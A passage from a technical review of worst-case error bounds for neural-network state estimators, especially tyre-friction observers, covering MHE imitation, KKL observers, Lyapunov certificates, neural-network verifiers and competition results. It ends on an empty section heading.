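A short window also limits how accurately the network can estimate friction. A car driving straight produces the same window on asphalt (μ = 1.0) as on ice (μ = 0.3), so the network gives the same estimate for both. That estimate is wrong by at least 0.35 on one of the two roads. Any theorem that guarantees a smaller error must therefore exclude straight driving.

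### Why a small test error is not a bound

Universal approximation theorems show that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. They do not give the number of units or show that training will find the weights. They also require a function to approximate, and on a straight road no function from the window to μ exists, because the same window can occur with many values of μ.

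Test-set error describes a particular trained network, but it is an average, so it can hide rare, large errors. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 0.7 in one window out of 100,000 and exact in all the others. The root-mean-square error is then only 0.002, but at 100 windows per second the car gets the bad estimate about once every 17 minutes. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, make a similar objection to statistical guarantees for learned observers, which typically bound the expected error under some distribution but not the largest error over a region.

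More testing does not amount to a proof. The TDNN has 100 inputs, so testing every combination of just two values for each would take about 10³⁰ input windows. Most of those windows are physically impossible, but a proof would have to establish which ones.

### Imitating moving horizon estimation

One way to get a worst-case bound is to start from an estimator that already has one. Alessandri, Baglietto and colleagues, in *Moving-horizon State Estimation for Nonlinear Systems using Neural Networks*, a 2008 conference paper, take an MHE scheme that tolerates imperfect optimisation and let a network do the optimising. The scheme looks for the state x̂ at the start of the window that minimises

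J = q|x̂ − x̄|² + Σ|y_i − h(x̂_i)|²

where x̄ is a prediction from the previous estimate, q is the weight on that prediction, y_i are the measurements and h(x̂_i) are the measurements that the model predicts. The network receives x̄ and the window of data and outputs x̂. If x̂ falls outside the known range of states, the software moves it to the nearest point inside.

The theorem requires the network's J to be within ε of the true minimum at every step. It also requires observability. Let δ be the smallest ratio, over all pairs of states, of the squared difference in their predicted measurements to the squared difference in the states themselves; δ must be positive. Without noise, the core of the argument is short:

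1. The true state x has cost q|x − x̄|², so the network's cost is at most q|x − x̄|² + ε.
2. The misfit part of the network's cost is at least δ|x̂ − x|².
3. The prediction part is at least q|x̂ − x|²/2 − q|x − x̄|².

Combining the three gives

|x̂ − x|² ≤ (2q|x − x̄|² + ε) / (δ + q/2)

The network's imperfection therefore adds ε/(δ + q/2) to the squared error at each step, beyond what exact MHE would allow. Alessandri and colleagues prove that, with noise, the bound converges if 8k²q/(q + δ) is below 1, where k is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics (the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between states). For an unknown constant such as μ on its own, k = 1, so q must be less than δ/7. On a straight road δ is zero, so no positive q satisfies the condition.

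Dividing by δ matters in practice well before δ reaches zero. For the earlier example tyre on a dry road, suppose the network's sum of squares over 50 noise-free readings is 40,000 N² above the minimum. The error in μ can then be as large as about 0.5 at tan α = 0.01, compared with about 0.02 at tan α = 0.08.

Ordinary training cannot supply ε, because it minimises an average. Alessandri and colleagues instead pose the minimax problem of finding a number of units and weights that keep the largest excess cost, over all predictions and all windows, below ε. If the largest excess is too high, they add units and train again. They prove that some finite number of units is enough for any ε, provided that J has a single global minimum for every window, but the proof does not give the number. The bound is computable in principle, but finding the largest excess is a non-convex search in which every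 trial point needs its own MHE solution, and if the search misses the worst window, the resulting ε is too small.

One advantage of measuring the excess cost rather than the distance from the MHE solution is that it allows for more than one good fit. In the sine tyre model of Ngoune and colleagues, slip angles of 0.08 and 0.13 rad give the same force. A network trained to copy the solver's answers would tend towards their average, 0.105 rad, where the modelled force peaks and is therefore too high. A cost criterion penalises that average but accepts either angle.

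In the paper's simulation, a network with 100 units learned to estimate the state of a two-state system. Under strong disturbances, it matched the online optimiser almost exactly (steady errors of 14.50 and 14.52, against 125.68 for an extended Kalman filter). Under the weakest disturbances, its error was 0.19 against the optimiser's 0.14, and it took 161 steps to converge instead of 52. Alessandri, Baglietto and colleagues later published a journal paper on the approach, *Moving-horizon state estimation for nonlinear systems using neural networks* (2011).

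Larger systems make the minimax search much harder. *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation* (Mobeen, Cristobal and colleagues, 2024), a review, describes a network that imitates MHE for an industrial polymerisation reactor. The network has 109 inputs, six hidden layers of 80 units and 9 outputs, or about 42,000 weights. Karg's doctoral thesis studies the same kind of reactor and examines how sensitive the closed loop is to such approximations.

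Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, validate a learned controller on random simulations. The same arithmetic would apply to a learned estimator. If 459 independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below 1% with 99% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure. Designers who test ten candidates on the same runs and keep one that passes need 688 runs for the 1% limit, since one of the ten may have passed by luck. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) uses Hoeffding's inequality for another learned controller. This method allows some failures but needs about 23,000 runs to bound the failure rate to within one percentage point.

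These figures have the advantage of involving no unknown approximation error, but they assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the driving in which the estimator will be used. Heavily overlapping windows from one drive are not independent, and a failure rate averaged over all trips can hide a much higher rate on icy bends.

### Networks that contract by design

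A recurrent network carries an internal state from one sample to the next, so the finite-memory argument no longer applies and an error could in principle last forever. Designers can rule this out by making the network contracting, which means that when two copies receive the same measurements, the distance between their internal states is multiplied by at most ρ < 1 at each sample.

Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, are contracting by construction. They are called "equilibrium" networks because each update solves an implicit equation for the neurons' outputs. A formula converts any choice of free parameters into weights that make the network contracting, so training can use ordinary gradient descent and the network remains contracting throughout.

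Contraction makes the copies agree with each other. For them to agree with the car, the true state must also be a solution of the network's equations, at least approximately. Suppose that the network, started from the true state, is off by at most d after one step. The error after k steps is then at most

ρ^k × (initial error) + d/(1 − ρ)

The designer can fix ρ in advance, but training does not bound the approximation error d. The effect of d also grows with the length of the memory. With d = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.5 for ρ = 0.98.

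Contraction also conflicts with estimating friction. During a straight stretch μ stays the same, so a good estimator might keep its estimate from the last bend. A contracting network cannot do this indefinitely, because under constant inputs it converges to one value regardless of what came before. At ρ = 0.98 and 100 samples per second, the influence of the last bend halves every 0.34 s and is negligible after 10 s. The estimate then stays at a value set by training, much as the estimator of Muntwiler and colleagues returns to its fixed prior.

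### KKL observers

Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observers get contraction from a change of coordinates. For a system ẋ = f(x) with measurement y = h(x), the designer looks for a map T such that z = T(x) obeys

ż = Az + By

The matrix A has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. By the chain rule, T has to satisfy the partial differential equation

(∂T/∂x) f(x) = A T(x) + B h(x)

The observer runs the z equation from any starting value. Its error e in the z coordinates obeys ė = Ae and decays to zero. An inverse map T* converts the observer's z into an estimate of x.

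The solution has a fairly concrete meaning. In *Learning-based Design of Luenberger Observers for Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2022) it appears as

T(x) = ∫ exp(Aτ) B h(x(τ)) dτ, from τ = −∞ to 0

where x(τ) is the past trajectory that leads to x. If A is diagonal, each coordinate is a fading average of past measurements. For one of their two-state test systems, Berin-Costain and colleagues use diagonal entries from −1 to −5. Their observer is a bank of five low-pass filters, plus a function that reads the state off the filter outputs.

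That function exists if different states always have different measurement histories. They cite a theorem that proves this for almost any choice of A and B with n_y(2n_x + 1) coordinates, where n_y is the number of measurements and n_x the number of states, as long as trajectories stay in a bounded region. One measurement and two states give five coordinates. The two cars on a straight road fail the first condition because their histories are identical, so T sends both friction values to the same z. The theorem also covers only systems without inputs, and a car has a steering input, but other authors have extended the theory to controlled systems.

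T rarely has a usable formula, and a formula for its inverse is usually even harder to find, so researchers train a network to approximate each. They simulate the system and the filters together from many starting points and fit the networks to the resulting pairs of x and z. Physics-informed training adds a penalty for violating the differential equation at sampled points.

This leaves two errors. The first is the residual, the amount by which the learned T violates its equation. With a single coordinate and A = −λ, a residual of at most R can leave a permanent error of R/λ in z, which the inverse map may then magnify. The second is the mismatch between the two networks, since encoding a state and then decoding it does not return exactly the original.

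The resulting bound may or may not be computable, depending on how it treats the inverse. *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025) writes the true inverse as the learned one plus an error that acts as unknown noise. That error can't be quantified because the true inverse is unknown. Berin-Costain and colleagues replace this error with the encode-and-decode error, which neural-network verification can bound over a whole region.

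*Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris, 2026) removes both errors from the noise-free limit. It builds the encoder around a network with an exact inverse. Each layer leaves some variables unchanged and scales and shifts the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged ones, so undoing a layer takes simple arithmetic. The observer decodes its current z into a state, evaluates the residual there and adds it to the z equation. If z is correct, the correction cancels the training error exactly, whatever the weights are.

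A correct estimate therefore stays correct. For a wrong one to converge, the corrected equation must also contract. The theorem asks for this at every point of a tube of radius R around the encoded trajectories, at some rate a. If the initial error lies inside the tube and the noise is too weak to push it out, the error in x is at most

L e^(−at) × (initial error in z) + (L/a) × (effect of the noise)

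where L limits how strongly the decoder magnifies errors. No approximation error appears. It has moved into the contraction condition, which depends on the slope of the residual and not on its size. A residual of 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, enough to overwhelm a contraction rate of 2.

The condition is a set of inequalities over a bounded region, so verification software could check it. But the theorem assumes that f is the true dynamics, and a sudden patch of ice could push the error outside the tube, where the theorem does not apply.

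### Learning the tyre while driving

The weights in all these designs stay fixed once the car is on the road. A neuro-adaptive observer changes them as it runs. Jeon, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous State Estimation and Tire Model Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, use one to learn lateral tyre forces. They write the force on each axle as a linear part, 2Cα, plus a correction

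γ Σ W_j σ_j(α), summed over j = 1 to 4

with fixed functions σ_j, a fixed scale γ and unknown weights W_j. A camera measures the car's lateral position and heading relative to the lane. The observer predicts both from a simple vehicle model and multiplies the prediction error by two sets of gains, one to correct the state and one to adjust the weights. It needs no force sensor.

The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function V, here a weighted sum of the squared state errors and weight errors. If the gains ensure that V̇ ≤ −2aV, both kinds of error shrink at least as fast as e^(−at). Jeon and colleagues choose a = 2 per second, which would halve the errors every 0.35 s. They look for gains by solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no positive eigenvalues.

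The proof assumes that some constant set of weights reproduces the true force exactly. No such set exists for the tyres in the simulations, which were run in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator. The tyre force lags behind the slip angle, so a plot of force against slip angle shows loops instead of a single curve. The theorem has no term for the resulting approximation error, so it gives no bound when that error is present.

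By the theorem, the weights also converge exponentially to their true values, yet Jeon and colleagues report that the estimated forces are correct even though the final weights differ with the starting values. This can happen in a steady bend, where the slip angle is constant, so the four functions σ_j are constant too and many combinations of weight errors cancel in the sum. The estimated force is then correct, the camera measurements show no discrepancy, and the weights stay wrong. V therefore stays positive and constant, which contradicts V̇ ≤ −2aV. As printed, the LMI has no solution for any positive a when an axle has more than one weight, so the gains that the paper lists for a = 2 cannot follow from it.

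In simulation, the observer still recovered the true front and rear cornering stiffnesses to within about 1%, with assumed values that were 14% too high at the front and 17% too high at the rear. To get good starting weights, Jeon and colleagues first ran a regularised least-squares fit on 4 seconds of data from a bend or lane change. They claim a correct tyre curve only for the slip angles that the manoeuvres covered.

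In *Integral Error-Based Adaptive Neural Identifier for Nonlinear Lateral Tire Forces*, Hong and Choi allow for an approximation error and prove that the observer's error ends up within a fixed radius of zero. This radius grows with the largest approximation error, which is unknown. Their update rule also pulls the weights gently towards zero, which stops them growing without limit but introduces some bias.

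To test whether the network has learned the tyre's behaviour or is only adjusting to recent data, the weights are frozen after a period of online learning and the earlier data are replayed. The table gives the root-mean-square force errors in a simulated slalom for two update rules, one using the current error and the other using an average of past errors that gives older ones less weight.

| | Current error | Averaged error |
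|---|---|---|
| While learning | 0.339 kN | 0.339 kN |
| Weights frozen at 32 s | 1.453 kN | 0.425 kN |
| Weights frozen at 40 s | 1.533 kN | 0.430 kN |

The two networks looked equally good while they were learning. But the rule that reacts to the current error followed the force by adjusting the weights quickly, and never settled on a tyre curve. In a separate step-steer test, neither network made good predictions beyond the period in which it had learned.

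A controller that needs only the present tyre force can use an observer whose weights never converge. But estimating the friction coefficient μ requires finding the level at which the force curve flattens out, which ordinary driving seldom reaches.

Weights can converge under stricter conditions, but only locally. Swapping two hidden units of a tanh network, or flipping the signs of one unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a network with 50 hidden units has more than 10⁷⁹ equivalent sets of weights. *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) treats the weights as a state and estimates them with MHE. At each step, it separates the directions in weight space that the current data determine from those they do not. It proves that if batches of data are selected in a particular way,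 the weight error shrinks to a level that approaches zero as the measurement noise does. An engineer can select such batches when training a network offline, but a network trained in a moving car is limited to the data its driver's actions produce.

### Certifying larger networks

In another design, the network is part of the observer's correction and its weights stay fixed after training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, consider a system with a known linear model plus an unknown term that combines disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. The observer estimates the state and the unknown term. It divides the gap between measured and predicted outputs by a small number g, and the network turns the result into corrections.

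The certificate is again a quadratic Lyapunov function and a linear matrix inequality (LMI). To make the network tractable, the proof uses only the fact that each tanh's output lies between zero and its input. The matrix gains a row for every neuron, so the problem grows quickly. On a model of the X-29 aircraft, a standard LMI solver took less than a second for 9 neurons, found no feasible solution for 128 and failed for 576.

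Wang and colleagues address this in two stages. They first sample many possible estimation errors and train the network to make V decrease at each of them, which takes little compute because it involves no large matrix. Then they fine-tune the weights by gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix until that eigenvalue is negative. The results for the network with 576 neurons are below.

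| Training | Time | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled points only | 100 s | 1.032 m |
| Matrix inequality only | 2,210 s | 0.266 m |
| Both stages | 895 s | 0.223 m |

A separate theorem covers the first stage. If V decreases with some margin at a sampled point, the network's Lipschitz constant guarantees that V does not increase in a small ball around that point. With enough successful samples, these balls almost certainly cover the whole region. However, the X-29 model has four states and four disturbances, so the errors have eight dimensions. If each ball's radius is a tenth of the region's width, 99% confidence of full coverage takes on the order of ten trillion samples. The second stage therefore provides the certificate.

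Even the full certificate does not make the error converge to zero. If the matrix inequality holds, V changes at a rate of at most

−c|η|² + 2gM‖P‖|η|

where η is the scaled estimation error, P is the matrix that defines V, c is a positive constant and M is the fastest rate at which the unknown term can change. For small η the second part is larger, so the error is only guaranteed to shrink until |η| reaches about 2gM‖P‖/c. The paper's pointwise condition, which asks for exponential decay at every error in the region, cannot hold near zero unless M is zero. Reducing g shrinks the final error but amplifies sensor noise, because the network's input is the output error divided by g.

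The bound contains no unknown approximation error because the inequality uses the actual trained weights, but it does depend on M. For the example tyre at tan α = 0.08, a drop in friction from 1.0 to 0.5 changes the force by 1,152 N. If that drop happens within one 10 ms sample, M must be at least 115,000 N/s, and the guaranteed error grows in proportion to M.

The proof also assumes that the linear model is correct. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of model errors by adding random errors to two of the X-29 model's matrices. At the highest level, where the errors were half as large as the matrices, the aircraft stayed within the prescribed limits in 56% of runs with the large network and 49% with a linear observer. In the successful runs, the average tracking error was 0.012 m with the large network and 0.205 m with the linear observer.

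## Error bounds computed for trained networks

Several guarantees for learned estimators depend on the worst-case error over a whole region, such as the largest amount by which a learned map violates the equation it is meant to satisfy. Testing gives only a lower limit on this error, because the error may be larger between test points. Neural-network verification gives an upper limit, called a certified bound, by computing bounds on the trained network's output that hold for every input in the region.

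### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Take a toy friction estimator with a single input x, a scaled force reading between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons of the ReLU type, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

μ̂ = 0.3 + h₁ − h₂

The estimate is 0.3 for negative x, rises to 0.8 at x = 0.5 and then stays there, so its true range is 0.3 to 0.8.

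Interval propagation carries the range of x through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second neuron lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives 0.3 + 1 − 0 = 1.3. The lower bound is 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2. Both bounds are correct, but the interval between them is three times as wide as the true range. An output of 1.3 would need h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 for the same x, but h₁ = 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 0.5. The bounds are loose because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x, and a deeper network loses more of this information at every layer.

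Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. Over the whole range, h₁ lies below (x + 1)/2, and h₂ lies above a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

μ̂ ≤ 0.3 + (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5)

With a slope of a = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.05. With a = 0, it would be 1.3, no better than the interval result. The same method gives a lower bound of 0.05.

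Branch-and-bound then splits the input range and repeats the calculation on each piece. Here, a single split at x = 0 closes the gap. For x below 0, both neurons output zero and the estimate is exactly 0.3. For x above 0, h₁ equals x, and the slope a = 1 gives μ̂ ≤ 0.3 + x − (x − 0.5) = 0.8.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | 1.05 |
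| Linear relaxation, one split at x = 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| True range | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proves that a function F is positive throughout a box of inputs. The program computes a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box and finds that function's minimum, which is always at a corner. If the minimum is positive, the proof is finished for that box. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. F can include a vehicle model and derivatives as well as networks. The α in the name stands for slopes like a, which the program tunes by gradient ascent. In large networks the program can split neurons instead of inputs, with one branch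 assuming that a neuron is on and the other that it is off. The β stands for the multipliers that bring these assumptions into the bounds.

A tanh neuron has no straight sections, so its relaxation becomes exact only as the pieces shrink to zero width. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, notes that the exact problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks. Splitting inputs also quickly increases the computation, since cutting each of 5 inputs into ten parts already gives 100,000 boxes. To reduce this work, Everett describes sampling some outputs first and then no longer splitting any box whose bounds already lie inside the sampled range.

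### What current verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by either proving the stated property or finding an input that violates it. The table shows the best tool's result on some of the problem sets.

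| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid flows, with sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
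| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The drone controller's network is the smallest in the table, but only two tools proved any of the 68 stability properties that hold. How much of the input space a property covers matters more. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, but each pixel typically varies by a few 255ths of its range. The safety certificates have to hold over the entire state space, and their systems have at most six state variables.

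Ribeiro and colleagues' friction network has about 5,100 weights and 100 inputs. A verifier could probably bound how far sensor errors can shift its estimate around one recorded window. Bounding the estimate over all windows a car might produce is much harder, unless a physical model ties the 100 inputs to a few underlying quantities. The activation type should not be an obstacle, because α,β-CROWN supports tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions as well as ReLU, which most competition networks use.

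Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every verifier to output a proof that other software can check.

### An error bound for a learned observer

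In March 2026, Berin-Costain and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify bounds on the error of learned KKL observers. In these observers, an encoder network maps a state to the outputs of a bank of linear filters, and a decoder network maps those outputs back to a state.

1. Let e be the difference between the actual filter outputs and the encoder's output for the true state. It obeys ė = Ae − r(x), where A holds the filter rates and r(x) is the residual, the amount by which the encoder violates its equation at x. If the residual never exceeds R and the slowest filter has rate λ, then e eventually shrinks to at most R/λ.
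2. The decoder magnifies this difference by at most its Lipschitz constant L.
3. Encoding a state and decoding it again misses the original by at most E.

The long-run estimation error is therefore at most L·R/λ + E. Verification supplies R, L and E, and the designer chooses λ.

Berin-Costain and colleagues computed the bound for two oscillators that often serve as tests. Each has two states, one of which is measured.

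| | Reverse Duffing | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|
| Largest residual, R | 0.000513 | 0.0077 |
| Lipschitz constant of decoder, L | 235.7 | 23 |
| Slowest filter rate, λ | 1 | 2 |
| Reconstruction error, E | 0.0598 | 0.023 |
| Certified long-run error | 0.181 | 0.112 |

The Duffing system simulations start with both states within ±3. Because the system conserves energy, the first state can reach about ±7.0 and the second about ±3.2, and the certificate covers a box of that size. An error of 0.181 is small relative to that box. Two-thirds of the error comes from the tiny residual, which the decoder can magnify 236-fold.

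R is a maximum, so a small average residual was not enough. After ordinary training, Berin-Costain and colleagues searched for the points where the encoder violated its equation most and trained it further on those. The encoders have roughly 70,000 and 100,000 weights, which is large for systems with two states.

In the simulations, the errors settle below the certified bounds. Berin-Costain and colleagues plot these errors but give no numerical values, so the margin is hard to judge. The bounds apply only in the long run, so the errors can exceed them while the observer converges.

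Sensor noise affects the certified error much more than imperfect training does. With noise scaled to 1% of the peak output and never above 0.033, the certified error for the Van der Pol system rises from 0.112 to 0.685, which is about a third of the measured state's amplitude. Part of this increase comes from the method of proof. Bounding each filter's response to the noise separately would reduce the certified error to about 0.57.

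The printed proof has a small gap because it defines L only for filter outputs that the encoder can produce, which form a two-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. The actual filter outputs generally lie slightly off that surface. Certifying L over a somewhat larger region would close the gap, though L might then be higher.

The theorem also requires exactly known dynamics, no control input and a state that never leaves the certified region. A car does not meet the first two conditions. Berin-Costain and colleagues list controlled systems and systems with more states as future work.

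### Certifying the observer and controller together

Even a certified estimator can destabilise a vehicle, because nonlinear systems have no general separation principle. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, avoid the problem by verifying the observer, the controller and the system as one. Their observer predicts the next state from a model f and adds a correction from a network φ:

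x̂_next = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

Here u is the control input, y is the measurement, and h(x̂) is the measurement implied by the estimate x̂. The last term ensures that a correct estimate stays correct. A second network computes u from x̂ and y.

The certificate concerns the pair ξ, made up of the true state and the estimation error. Training also produces a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The verifier then checks that every point in a box meets at least one of two conditions:

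- V(ξ) is at least some level ρ, so the point lies outside the region for which the certificate makes any promise.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next point is still in the box.

Any trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ must then converge to the target with zero estimation error, so one certificate covers both error convergence and closed-loop stability. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, including at points from which the system may never recover. When Yang and colleagues tried that condition on a simulated drone, their search found violations throughout training.

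Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum with a weak motor and only its angle measured, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and senses the ground with six lidar rays. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the drone, compared with 33 seconds and 1.1 hours for controllers that receive the true state. The drone problem has eight dimensions, counting states and errors, and they name dimension as the main limit of their approach. They also assume an exact model and noise-free measurements, so the only uncertainty is in the initial state and the initial estimate.

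No certificate of this kind can exist for an observer that estimates sideslip angle, yaw rate and the friction coefficient μ, even though its three states and three errors are within that limit. The natural target for a stability controller is straight driving, where the measurements contain no information about μ. A wrong estimate of μ can therefore persist indefinitely, so V cannot keep falling. A certificate might exist for an observer of sideslip angle and yaw rate alone, if the tyre model were known.

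*Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) had already given conditions under which a learned observer and controller are stable together from any starting point. The conditions are matrix inequalities, like those Wang and colleagues use, and this joint result covers only linear systems. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the verifier's splitting during training, so the networks learn to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions over whole boxes as well as at sampled points. It treats learned observers as Yang and colleagues do, with the estimation error as an extra input. The competition's drone problems come from a controller trained with this technique.

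### Reachability when the estimate is uncertain

Another approach is to assume a bound on the estimation error and check whether the vehicle stays safe. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For every state on a grid, they compute how close to failure the worst sequence of errors within the bound could bring the system. States with a positive remaining margin are safe.

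The method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images, and a simple control law uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline. The analysis proved the starting position safe for error bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors seen on test images. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but other steering gains still passed.

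About one test image in 310 therefore had an error larger than the proof assumes, and the proof does not apply when such an error occurs. A friction estimator that runs 100 times per second with the same failure rate would exceed its assumed bound about once every 3 seconds. The reachability analysis is rigorous, but it relies on an error bound estimated from test data.

A rover example from Lin and colleagues is closer to the friction problem. They computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark without headlights while estimating its position from camera images. The assumed error bound grows by 0.1 m per second until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. One could model friction in the same way, with uncertainty that grows after each bend that gives information about it. But a car can reset that uncertainty only by braking or steering hard enough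 to make the tyres slip.

The rover example also shows that random testing is a weak substitute for reachability analysis. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors for each grid state, and these runs missed many unsafe states that the reachability analysis found.

Everett explains that looseness in the bounds accumulates under feedback, because the bounds on one output determine the range of the next input. Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of NNV, a tool that propagates sets of states step by step. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. A faster controller makes this worse because it takes more steps per second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that earlier proofs for the taxiing aircraft assumed one control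 update per second, and that the area proved safe shrank as the rate rose. The paper's method replaces the network with local linear models, each with an error margin, and analyses the motion in continuous time. Verifiers struggled to check those margins in 2024, but by 2026 nine tools in the competition solved all 60 problems derived from that work.

### Verified estimators and the missing reference value

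The competition includes an aviation estimator that closely resembles a friction network. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining life from a window of sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked limit how far the estimate may move when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading shifts, or to stay within an expected range for given input ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding violations of the other 17.

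None of these properties compares the estimate with the part's true remaining life, because verification covers only the network's inputs and outputs, which do not include the true value. To bound the estimation error, the specification also needs a model of how the true value produces the measurements.

For estimators that work from images, researchers have used a generative network to model the camera. One set of competition problems concerns estimating the distance to a vehicle ahead. A generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one function with five inputs and compares the estimate with the input distance. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the error bound in 8 and finding violations in 12. The proofs for the taxiing aircraft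 use the same approach, with images reduced from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16. Such proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

The competition's 30 problem sets do not include a friction, sideslip or battery-charge estimator. The friction network of Ribeiro and colleagues and the tyre-force networks of Jeon and colleagues and of Hong and Choi were also published without bounds from a verifier. Such bounds may exist unpublished, for instance in a manufacturer's internal files, but the published evidence for certified estimation comes from other systems.

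For friction, the brush model could serve as the generator. It would compute a window of forces from μ, stiffness, load and a path of slip angles, and the verifier would compare the network's estimate with the input μ. The model also limits the accuracy any network could achieve. At tan α = 0.01, the example tyre on a road with μ = 0.5 produces almost the same force as a 5% softer tyre on a road with μ = 1.0. Unless the network is extremely sensitive to its inputs, its two estimates will also be almost the same, so one must be wrong by at least about 0.25. If the specification allows for a 5% softer tyre and requires a smaller error, the verifier will find a violation however good the training was. At tan α = 0.08, the same reasoning gives a minimum error of only about 0.03.

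A certified friction bound would therefore need a specified slip range and stiffness tolerance within which it holds. Errors in the brush model would also affect the bound, as they affect a least-squares fit.

### From real numbers to code on the ECU

Most verification algorithms prove bounds for exact real arithmetic, but the network runs on an electronic control unit (ECU), an embedded computer that rounds every result. Suppose rounding changes the toy network's weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.99. At x = 1, the output becomes 0.3 + 1 − 0.495 = 0.805, above the proven limit of 0.8.

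Rounding errors in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic are usually tiny, and a bound with a little slack absorbs them. Ladner and colleagues still had to change the rules of their competition for verification tools because of these errors. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed software version. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points but could not overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on details such as the order of operations. PyRAT, which finished third, accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

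Lyapunov proofs are delicate near the target state, where the Lyapunov function V and its required decrease both approach zero. In their example, Li and colleagues require V to fall by 10% per step but allow a slack of 10⁻⁶, so the proof guarantees only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵.

Quantisation is a bigger change. Engineers often store a network's weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. In the certified Duffing observer, the output of the slowest filter can range over about ±7, so storing it in 8 bits causes a rounding error of up to 0.028. The decoder could magnify that to 6.5, about 36 times the certified error of 0.181. With 16 bits the extra error would be at most about 0.025, and with 32-bit floating point less than 0.0001.

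Designers can verify the quantised network directly. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million weights, nearly all of them restricted to +1 or −1. Alternatively, designers can bound the largest difference between the original and quantised networks over the whole region and add it to the certified error. Either way, the analysis has to use the same rounding and overflow rules as the code on the ECU.

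## Simulations that compare the two on the same data

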